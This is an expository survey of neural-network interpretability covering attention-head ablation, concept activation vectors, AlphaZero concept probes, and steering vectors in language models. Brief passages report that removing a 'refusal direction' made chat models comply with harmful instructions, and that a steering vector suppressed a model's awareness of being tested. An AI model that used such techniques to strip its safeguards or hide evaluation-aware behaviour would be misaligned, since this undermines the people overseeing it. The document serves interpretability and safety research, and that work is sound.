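Induction heads are a well-known example. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and makes it more likely as the next word. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues searched for these heads with a prefix-matching score, the average share of a head's attention that goes to the expected position. They computed the score on random sequences, where grammar and meaning can't produce the pattern. They also ablated heads to measure their effect on the model's predictions.

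A high score doesn't prove that a head does this job. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) calls the score a proxy and uses it to choose heads for ablation. The researchers ablated the 1% and 3% of heads with the highest scores and, for comparison, equal numbers of random heads from the same layers. Without that comparison, a drop in performance might only show that ablating any heads in those layers is harmful.

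Ablation results can also be wrong because of coding errors. A layer computes its heads separately and then mixes their outputs, so zeroing part of the layer's final output doesn't remove one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this mistake with a correct ablation on a copying task. The effects measured by the two methods were almost unrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes switching heads off by setting all their attention scores to −10⁹. As described, this would spread a head's attention evenly rather than switch the head off, because softmax turns equal scores into equal weights.

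Another problem with attention patterns is that many heads send most of their attention to the first word, whatever the text. This pattern is called an attention sink. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found it in many of the heads with the largest measured effects, and so filtered out heads whose attention to the first position rose for every word in the sample.

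Attention can also look the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. Where the model was most inclined to use the word, the word's mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model disobeyed and 1.2% when it obeyed. "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These figures are averages over heads and layers, which could hide a difference in a few heads.

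An attention pattern can help predict a model's behavior even when it doesn't cause that behavior. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to judge strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: the string has as many opening as closing parentheses, or the parentheses are properly nested. The string ")(" satisfies the first rule but not the second. In some models, a head's attention distinguished positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from other positions, and these models usually applied the nesting rule to new strings.

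Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. As expected, models with one type of these heads became worse at applying the nesting rule. Models with another type, which was just as good a sign of the rule, became better at it, so those heads had been interfering with it. The models were tiny and the task was artificial, but the experiment also exposed a weakness of ablation. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. An ablation that does no damage on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant.

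## Testing image classifiers with concept activation vectors

Saliency maps and attention weights highlight parts of one input, such as pixels in a photograph of a zebra, but they don't show whether a network relies on stripes to recognize zebras in general. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test for this kind of reliance. The user chooses a concept and supplies example pictures of it, and the test measures whether moving the network's activations toward the concept raises the score for a class. The network doesn't need retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be among its labels.

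### From example pictures to a score

Suppose a user wants to know whether "striped" matters to a network that recognizes zebras. They collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record the network's activations for both sets at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary that points to the striped side. Researchers later proposed other ways to find the direction, such as pattern-based CAVs.

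Now take a picture x of a zebra. Let a be its activations at that layer and h(a) the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. The picture's sensitivity to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

which is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move slightly along the CAV. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive:

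TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

For example, take a layer with two neurons and a CAV of (1, 0). If the gradient for one picture is (1, −1), then S = 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1, so the picture counts as positive. If three other pictures have gradients of (0.5, 2), (−0.2, 1) and (3, 0), their values of S are 0.5, −0.2 and 3. Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4. The picture with an S of 3 counts no more than the one with 0.5. Kim and colleagues chose this measure because it is easy to interpret, and noted that researchers could use one that takes size into account.

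A linear classifier will find some boundary between almost any two sets of pictures, so even a meaningless set produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, which halves the significance threshold, for instance from 0.05 to 0.025. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a CAV for "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras, but it failed this test.

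Passing the test is a fairly weak result. If the scores of 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard error of about 0.009, so even an average of 0.53 would differ significantly from 0.5. The test also can't detect badly chosen concept pictures, because only the random pictures change between runs.

### The first experiments

Kim and colleagues tried the method on GoogLeNet and Inception v3. Many results matched common sense. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Using only 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine, they found that "arms" mattered more for dumbbells than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with an earlier synthesized image of a dumbbell that had an arm attached. The networks were also sensitive to gender and race, though nobody had trained them to recognize either. "Female", for example,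 was highly relevant to the class "apron".

Results like these are plausible, but nobody knows the right answers for these networks, so Kim and colleagues built a case in which they could estimate them. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. They then trained four networks, replacing a different share of the captions with random words for each network. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they measured accuracy again without the captions, since a network that relied on them should do much worse.

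For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score rose along with accuracy. This is decent evidence that TCAV can track what a network uses, although it covers only a few networks and two concepts that are easy to tell apart.

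Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, to judge the same networks from saliency maps. They used integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to make maps for networks trained with 0% and 100% random captions. In each task, a participant saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, each on a 10-point scale. Participants identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

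The comparison somewhat favors TCAV because the participants had to draw a general conclusion from a few maps, while TCAV gave a number for each of two concepts that the researchers already knew to be relevant. No participants tried to judge the networks from TCAV scores.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can use explanations made of concepts, though it used weighted lists of concepts rather than TCAV scores. The 125 participants marked which concepts appeared in a picture and then guessed which of four classes the model had chosen. With lists of 8 concepts they were right 64.8% of the time, hardly better than the 60.0% for people who had only seen example pictures of each class. Longer lists made the concepts harder to spot, and people recognized 71.7% of those present when the list had 8 concepts but 56.8% when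 it had 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32.

The most practical early experiment used a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2, and the network often mistook level 1 for level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at level 1. TCAV had suggested a cause for a known error, but Kim and colleagues didn't try to correct the cause and check whether the error went away.

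### Different pictures, different vectors

A CAV depends on the pictures used to compute it as well as on the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the pictures matter by computing two sets of CAVs for 32 concepts in one network, which classified scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They computed one set from 19,733 labeled pictures in the ADE20k collection and the other from 10,103 in Pascal. Both sets detected their concepts well, with average scores of 0.92 and 0.88, where guessing would give 0.5.

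But the two vectors for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and −0.02 for "rock". Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the two collections show different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. Some of the difference may also come from the fitting, since many directions in a high-dimensional space can separate the same two sets of pictures.

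Much smaller differences can reverse a result. In the example with two neurons, a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original CAV of (1, 0). But for the picture with a gradient of (1, −1), the new CAV gives S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 instead of 1. Two researchers could therefore test "striped" on the same network, both pass the significance test and reach opposite conclusions.

As a remedy, Ramaswamy and colleagues propose taking the concept pictures from a source similar to the network's training data, though they admit that this is hard because few large collections have labels for concepts. They also recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they are supposed to explain. They found that explanations of one scene classifier used toilets and showers to explain bathrooms, even though the classifier was better at detecting bathrooms than either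 object, so it makes little sense to say that it recognizes bathrooms by them.

An attacker can also alter TCAV's results by making subtle changes to the concept pictures, as Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*. They called for better security around interpretation methods as well as models.

### Layers, overlapping concepts and positions

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied three more ways TCAV scores can mislead. They used ImageNet photographs and Elements, a set of artificial pictures in which they controlled the color, shape, texture and position of every object.

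One problem is that the user has to choose a layer. Suppose f is the part of the network that turns the activations a₁ of one layer into the activations of a later one. The CAVs v₁ and v₂ for these layers have the same effect if, for every input,

f(a₁ + v₁) = f(a₁) + v₂

A single ReLU unit shows why this usually fails. Adding 1 to an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 2, but adding 1 to an input of −2 leaves it at 0, so no single v₂ matches both changes. Nicolson and colleagues proved that the equation can hold only if f is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats with period v₁, which is unlikely in a real network.

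To measure how consistent the results are across layers, Nicolson and colleagues compared each layer's TCAV score with the average score of random CAVs at that layer. If p is the share of layers in which the concept scores above this average, the consistency score is |2(p − 0.5)|. It is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if three out of four do, and 0 if they are evenly split. For 16 concepts and 6 ImageNet classes in the ResNet-50 network, the average consistency score was 0.87. About 2% of the consistency scores were 0, and 14% were 0.5 or less. Layers therefore usually agree, but a user who tests only one may get a result that does not hold in the others. In ResNet-50, for example, testing one late layer suggested that stripes raise the scores for tigers and leopards, while testing earlier layers suggested no effect, although a classifier could detect stripes with over 96% accuracy in all of them.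 The researchers recommend testing several layers.

A CAV may also represent more than its label. Kim and colleagues had seen this when they ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO" and got pinstripes at the top. Nicolson and colleagues studied the effect with a network that had to recognize striped triangles. When every combination of color, shape and texture was equally common in its training data, only "striped" and "triangle" had consistently high TCAV scores. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" also had a high score. They consider this score misleading because the network recognized all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, whatever their color. That isn't conclusive, because the network could have used red as extra evidence of a triangle without needing it.

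They advise users to compute the similarity between the CAVs of related concepts and to remember that a high score for one may be due to another. Contrasting the concept with similar ones instead of random pictures, a method from the original paper, may also help. For example, users can contrast stripes with dots and meshes so that the CAV reflects what is specific to stripes.

A CAV can also depend on position. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid, and a CAV has a separate set of numbers for each cell. If most of the example pictures have stripes on the left, the CAV will mean something like "stripes on the left". Users can check for this by plotting the length of the vector formed by each cell's numbers. Nicolson and colleagues used this property to test a network trained to recognize striped triangles on the left. CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores,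 while those for stripes on the right often scored no better than random ones. This correctly showed that the network treated the two sides differently.

### A convincing result that fell apart

Medical researchers have applied CAVs to skin lesions, breast cancer and tissue slides, among other things. Nicolson and colleagues tried their checks on a melanoma classifier they had trained on public data. They tested 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and three features that shouldn't matter: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

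The TCAV scores looked good even though the CAVs behind them were poor. Scores for irregular and atypical features were high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. But when Nicolson and colleagues used random pictures as the contrast, the linear classifiers detected the clinical concepts with only 50% to 65% accuracy. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when they instead used pictures in which a doctor had marked the feature as absent, but concepts with opposite meanings then often became each other's closest match. For instance, the CAV for regular blood vessels was most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, probably because both had the same contrast pictures.

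Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. The scores still agreed with medical knowledge, so a researcher who checked only whether the results made sense would have accepted them. The CAVs for the three irrelevant features were more accurate, but their results were also largely inconclusive. Scores at one layer suggested that a ruler made a malignant diagnosis more likely, while scores at another suggested the opposite, and the accuracy of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point.

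### Looking for chess concepts in AlphaZero

Some of the most ambitious work with concept vectors has been on chess, where researchers used the vectors without the TCAV score. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examines whether it still learned concepts that people use.

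Software can calculate many chess concepts exactly, so "Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" didn't need example pictures to define them. The researchers took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and wrote code for 116 more, such as whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, using every layer of the network and versions saved at different points during training. They also trained probes on the raw board, on the network with its initial random weights, and on random labels. These comparisons show how much of a probe's success comes from what the network has learned.

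For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly over the first layers and leveled off by about the tenth of 20 blocks. McGrath and colleagues also tried to use these concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. The number and value of the pieces mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a coauthor, noticed a similar order before he saw the other results. He studied games between versions of AlphaZero and judged that it first learned what pieces are worth and then when a king is in danger.

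Some of the probes' errors suggest that AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead, which Stockfish does in a separate search. In all 12 positions where a probe most overestimated White's chances compared with Stockfish, White could capture Black's queen. But as usual with probes, these results don't show that AlphaZero uses the concepts.

Human concepts may also describe only part of what such a network does. In later versions of AlphaZero, Stockfish's measure of material became harder to predict from the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50% to 65% in deeper layers.

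### Teaching grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't already have. They couldn't collect labeled examples of an unknown concept, so they used AlphaZero's choices. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations when it considers a move. For each concept, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected. They then searched for a vector that scored the preferred positions higher at every step, with as few nonzero entries as possible.

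This produced many candidates, which they filtered in two ways. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether combinations of patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept's vector better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

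Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
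| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later.

All four players improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. But the experiment can't show that they learned these particular concepts. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. No grandmaster studied random positions for comparison, though the researchers had run a similar control on the early version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions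 from AlphaZero's games.

The concepts are also hard to identify. With TCAV, the user supplies a label, though the vector may not match it. Schut and colleagues found vectors that had no labels and could describe them only loosely, for example as maneuvers that span the whole board.

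## From concept activation vectors to steering and reading directions

Language model researchers now add directions, called steering vectors, to a model's activations to change what it writes. They also compare activations with directions, called reading vectors, to monitor the model. Both closely resemble concept activation vectors (CAVs). The mathematics mostly supports the view that the newer methods are CAVs under other names, used without credit, but the history supports only part of it.

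### A small step and a large one

TCAV, the test that Kim and colleagues built on CAVs, measures how a class score h responds when the activations a move very slightly along the concept vector v. Steering moves them by a larger amount, α. The Taylor expansion behind attribution patching also connects these two:

h(a + αv) − h(a) = α ∇h(a)·v + ½ α² vᵀHv + …

TCAV uses only ∇h(a)·v, from the first-order term, so it approximates steering roughly as attribution patching approximates activation patching. If everything after the chosen layer were linear, TCAV would predict the effect of steering exactly.

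In a real network the higher-order terms matter, so TCAV can get even the direction of a large intervention's effect wrong. For example, if a layer has one neuron and the score is h(a) = 4a − a², the gradient at a = 0 is 4, and TCAV counts the concept as raising the score. Adding 1 to the activation raises the score from 0 to 3, but adding 5 lowers it to −5.

Steering a language model also has effects that no single derivative captures. The researcher usually adds the vector again at each new word, and the altered words become part of the model's input for the words after them. One could compute a TCAV score for the next word, but it wouldn't help much in predicting the paragraph that follows.

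### Two ways to find the direction

The original CAV consists of the weights of a classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, reversed the prediction. They used the label t to predict each neuron's activation, and took the slopes of these regressions as the vector. They call the result a pattern-based CAV:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

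For a concept that is either present or absent, this is simply the difference of means, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. To see why, let t be 1 with the concept and 0 without it. Let p be the share of examples with the concept, and μ₁ and μ₀ the average activations of the two groups. The average of t is then p, the average activation is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, and the average of a times t is pμ₁. So

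cov(a, t) = pμ₁ − p[pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀] = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

and since var(t) = p(1 − p), dividing leaves μ₁ − μ₀. Labels of 1 and −1 give a vector half as long that points the same way.

Classifier weights can point in a different direction from the difference of means, because a good classifier also has to cancel out variation that makes the two groups overlap. Suppose stripes add (1, 0) to the activations of two neurons. Brightness varies a lot between pictures, with or without stripes, and each unit of it adds (4, −3). With enough pictures, brightness averages out, so the difference of means is (1, 0). But the first neuron alone is a poor guide to stripes, because a unit of brightness changes it four times as much as stripes do. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) cancel the brightness, since 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, and stripes still add 0.6 to the classifier's output. If nothing else varies, these weights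 separate the pictures perfectly.

These are the two CAVs from the earlier example, where tilting the vector from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) changed one picture's sensitivity from 1 to −0.2. A classifier can therefore detect stripes very well and still give the wrong sign for their effect. Steering with its weights would also raise the second neuron, which stripes don't affect.

The scale of the activations causes another problem. Multiplying one neuron's activations by 1,000 multiplies its entry in the difference of means by 1,000, but divides its weight in an unpenalized logistic regression by the same factor. Putting all neurons on a common scale first would prevent this, but Pahde and colleagues note that people who train CAVs commonly skip that step.

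They tested both kinds of vector on networks where they had planted the concept. They stamped timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin lesion collection, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one class, and generated artificial birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the wing. Because they could produce the same picture with and without the concept, they knew the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the vector from a support vector machine (SVM), the usual classifier for CAVs, although the SVM separated the examples better.

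The choice also affected TCAV scores. For the birds, the score should be far from 0.5, since only the defining part predicts the class. The difference of means gave the most extreme scores possible in all three networks tested, while classifier weights did so in only one. However, distance from 0.5 ignores the sign, so a score near 0 would also count as a success, even though it would suggest that wings made the network less likely to predict the class.

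In another experiment, they tried to make the networks ignore the timestamps by training them further with a penalty on any gradient along the CAV. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of attribution dropped from 0.62 to 0.26 with the difference of means, but only to 0.55 with the SVM. In the two other networks, neither vector had much effect. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present.

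### The same vector in language models

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only two prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the result by a coefficient, and added it to the model's activations on another prompt. This is a difference of means with one example on each side. In GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. A weakness is that, with only one pair, any accidental difference between the two prompts also goes into the vector.

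Contrastive activation addition, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averages over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question and differs only in the answer letter at the end, where one letter shows the behavior and the other its opposite. The vector is

v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, behavior) − a(question, opposite)]

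The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is exactly a pattern-based CAV, with a behavior as the concept. In a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, adding the vector for accepting correction raised the average probability of such answers from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector did not work in this test. Adding it slightly lowered the probability of sycophantic answers, from 0.63 to 0.60. In both models tested, larger multipliers made the text worse.

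In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the heads whose probes were most accurate. Like Pahde and colleagues, they then had to choose a direction, in this case for shifting those heads' outputs. They compared the direction given by the probe's weights with the one between the average true and average false activations. Their intervention raised the Alpaca model's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but stronger intervention made the model less helpful.

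The reading vectors in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) are a looser match for concept activation vectors. Zou and colleagues pair up examples, subtract one set of activations from the other in each pair, and find the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. This works without labels, but the component can follow something other than the concept. In the earlier example, if the pictures in each pair typically differed by one unit of brightness, that difference would have a length of 5, against 1 for stripes, and the component would mostly follow brightness. If the pictures in each pair were equally bright, it would follow stripes. Zou and colleagues got better results when paired examples were alike except for the concept. A principal component also doesn't show which end of the line means "more", so they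 used a few extra examples to settle the sign. They used these examples to choose a layer too.

On TruthfulQA, they used a vector for truthfulness to choose among the answers. Averaged over three sizes of Llama 2, this method was right 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the examples used to compute the vector. Choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability was right 32% of the time.

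### Who cited whom

Zou and colleagues cite the TCAV paper as one of four works that located concepts as directions in a network's activations. The papers on activation addition and contrastive activation addition do not cite it. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both the TCAV paper and the paper by Li and colleagues, so at least one of the early steering teams knew the older method first-hand. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) survey more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* and describe the work of Turner's and Li's teams as the initial work on activation steering.

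More recent work on images explicitly credits Kim and colleagues. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) cite them, call all the vectors CAVs, and argue that steering a language model is practically the same as removing a concept from an image model. So it is fair to say that some prominent steering papers left out an important precedent, but not that the whole field hid it.

A missing citation doesn't show that anyone borrowed the idea, either. Subtracting two averages is an obvious idea, and steering has other plausible sources, several older than TCAV. Turner and colleagues name some sources for their own work, including the 2013 word-vector arithmetic that Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention. By 2016, researchers working on image generators were making a face smile by adding a direction to the network's internal representation of it. This is closer to steering than TCAV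 is in one important respect, because it changed the network's output.

Among earlier work on language models, Turner's and Li's teams both cite the Plug-and-Play Language Model, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues introduced around 2019. It uses a separate classifier to push a model's activations toward text with a chosen attribute. If the classifier is linear, this resembles steering with a CAV, because the push that most increases the classifier's output is along its weights, and Kim and colleagues defined a CAV as the weights of a linear classifier. In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues extracted what they called steering vectors by searching for activations that made a frozen model produce a particular sentence.

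Even the formula for the pattern-based CAV came from brain imaging, where scientists had been misreading classifier weights as maps of brain activity. Stefan Haufe and colleagues worked it out in 2014. In 2018, Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues, including Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, applied the distinction between weights and patterns to explaining neural networks.

By the strict standard set out at the start, the concept vector has been absorbed under another name, because contrastive activation addition computes the same vector as one version of the CAV. The TCAV score has not been absorbed, because steering doesn't count how often a derivative is positive. "Absorbed" here refers only to what the methods compute. Historically, steering vectors seem to derive less from CAVs than from earlier work that both drew on.

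### Comparing the directions side by side

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared most of these directions on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each layer they studied, they took 500 concept descriptions from a published list of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Another language model wrote replies that expressed each concept. They fitted each direction to just 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. For the detection test, they added difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense.

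For steering, a language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the final score 0, so an incoherent reply gets no credit for expressing the concept. To keep the comparison fair, Wu and colleagues chose each vector's strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

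The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. For steering, prompting the model worked best, and fine-tuning came second. SAEs did worse than the difference of means at both tasks. ReFT-r1, a new method by the same team, was the only direction-based method that could compete with prompting and fine-tuning. It trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to produce it.

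Wehner and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about prompting. Across published comparisons, they found that controlling a model through its representations tends to work better than prompting or fine-tuning. Many of those comparisons probably come from researchers introducing a steering method, who have less reason to perfect the prompt, so AxBench seems to be better evidence for the kinds of concepts it tests. But those tests favor prompting, because a model can easily follow a request to mention a bridge. It is less obvious that a prompt could suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, as the vector did.

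The verdict on SAEs may also be too harsh. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that SAE features came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on AxBench when a supervised procedure selected and labeled the features. Using supervision narrows the performance gap but gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, which are supposed to find concepts without labeled examples.

SwordBench, a benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues, covers 16 ways of computing a CAV for image models. Pattern-based CAVs and the difference of means have identical scores throughout, which confirms the algebra. FastCAV, a third method published in 2025, also has the same scores. It subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of those with the concept. When the two groups are the same size, this gives (μ₁ − μ₀)/2, which has the same direction as the difference of means.

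The benchmark removes a direction instead of adding one. It replaces an image's activations h with h − (v·h)v, where v has length 1, which leaves no component along v. One set of tests uses photographs of celebrities labeled for 39 concepts, such as "bald" and "smiling", and a classifier that tells men from women. Removing "bald" should not affect the classifier's accuracy on people who have hair. Other tests print a word over a picture as a watermark, such as "husky" over a cat, and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns after removing the direction for the printed text. The table gives results for three directions. The face tests used the model DINOv2, and the watermark tests used SigLIP.

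| Direction | Detecting the concept (0.5 is guessing) | Similarity to the closest other concept | Accuracy lost on faces without the concept | Watermark damage remaining (cat, goldfish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM weights | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.02 points | 39%, 69% |
| Difference of means | 0.83 | 0.82 | 15.3 points | 11%, 19% |
| Principal component of differences | 0.56 | 0.96 | 2.8 points | 4%, 15% |

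On the faces, the SVM was clearly better than the difference of means, which seems to contradict Pahde and colleagues. The likely reason is that concepts in these photographs occur together. Nearly all bald celebrities are presumably men, so the difference between the average bald face and the average face with hair also includes the differences between men and women. Removing all of these differences damages the classifier.

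The stripes example shows the same thing. If striped pictures were half a unit brighter on average, the difference of means would be (1, 0) + 0.5 × (4, −3) = (3, −1.5), which is mostly brightness, while classifier weights of (0.6, 0.8) would still cancel brightness exactly. Classifier weights therefore deviate from the concept's direction when another feature varies independently of the concept, whereas the difference of means deviates when the two are correlated. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work.

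The researchers had the same pictures with and without the watermark text, so nothing else differed, and the difference of means did much better than the SVM. Principal components did better still on these exact pairs, even though they were poor at detecting the watermark. Principal components hardly detected the concepts in the faces, where the pairs were random. When the pictures were blurred instead of watermarked, the best direction recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy, and the principal component of the differences reduced accuracy further.

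### What steering gained and what it left behind

Steering's main contribution was to test directions by experiment. A high TCAV score shows that a class score would rise if the activations moved slightly toward the concept, but TCAV never moves them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computed a refusal direction as a difference of means and removed it at every layer and word. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions then largely complied. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Together, these results are strong evidence that refusal depends on something along that direction, which a derivative alone could not provide.

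Steering can also have side effects, which researchers can measure. Panickssery and colleagues tested their steered model on general knowledge questions, where the average probability of a correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Kim and colleagues did not need such a test because TCAV does not change the network.

The basic steering methods, activation addition and contrastive activation addition, each produce a single vector and drop TCAV's main safeguard, which was to retrain each CAV against different sets of random pictures and test whether the results were significant. A visible change in the text partly makes up for this, but adding any other vector of the same size might cause some of that change. Hand-picked examples make the effect harder to judge. Turner and colleagues disclose that they tried different prompt pairs until they found ones that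 worked, then showed the most compelling of the first three completions for each.

Researchers also tend to pick the layer where steering works best, whereas Nicolson and colleagues advise testing CAVs in several layers. Contrastive activation addition vectors transfer fairly well between layers. When Panickssery and colleagues added a vector from layer 13 of Llama 2 at other layers, it still worked, and worked even better at some earlier ones, although its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Transfer is probably easier in language models because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

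Without the TCAV score, researchers also lost a measure of how often a concept has a positive effect. A score of 0.75 means that the concept has no positive effect on a quarter of the pictures, which an average can hide. If steering raises the probability of a behavior by 0.5 on three prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on a fourth, the average effect is an increase of 0.3, even though steering backfired on one prompt in four. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that this happens often. Earlier work by Daniel Tan and colleagues had found that steering does nothing or backfires on some prompts, and that some behaviors can't be steered at all.

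Braun looked for the cause by testing contrastive activation addition on the smallest Llama 2 chat model, using 36 sets of questions about the model's behavior and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behavior were well separated along the steering vector. Researchers can check both conditions before steering, and these checks resemble the ones Nicolson and colleagues applied to the CAVs for their melanoma classifier.

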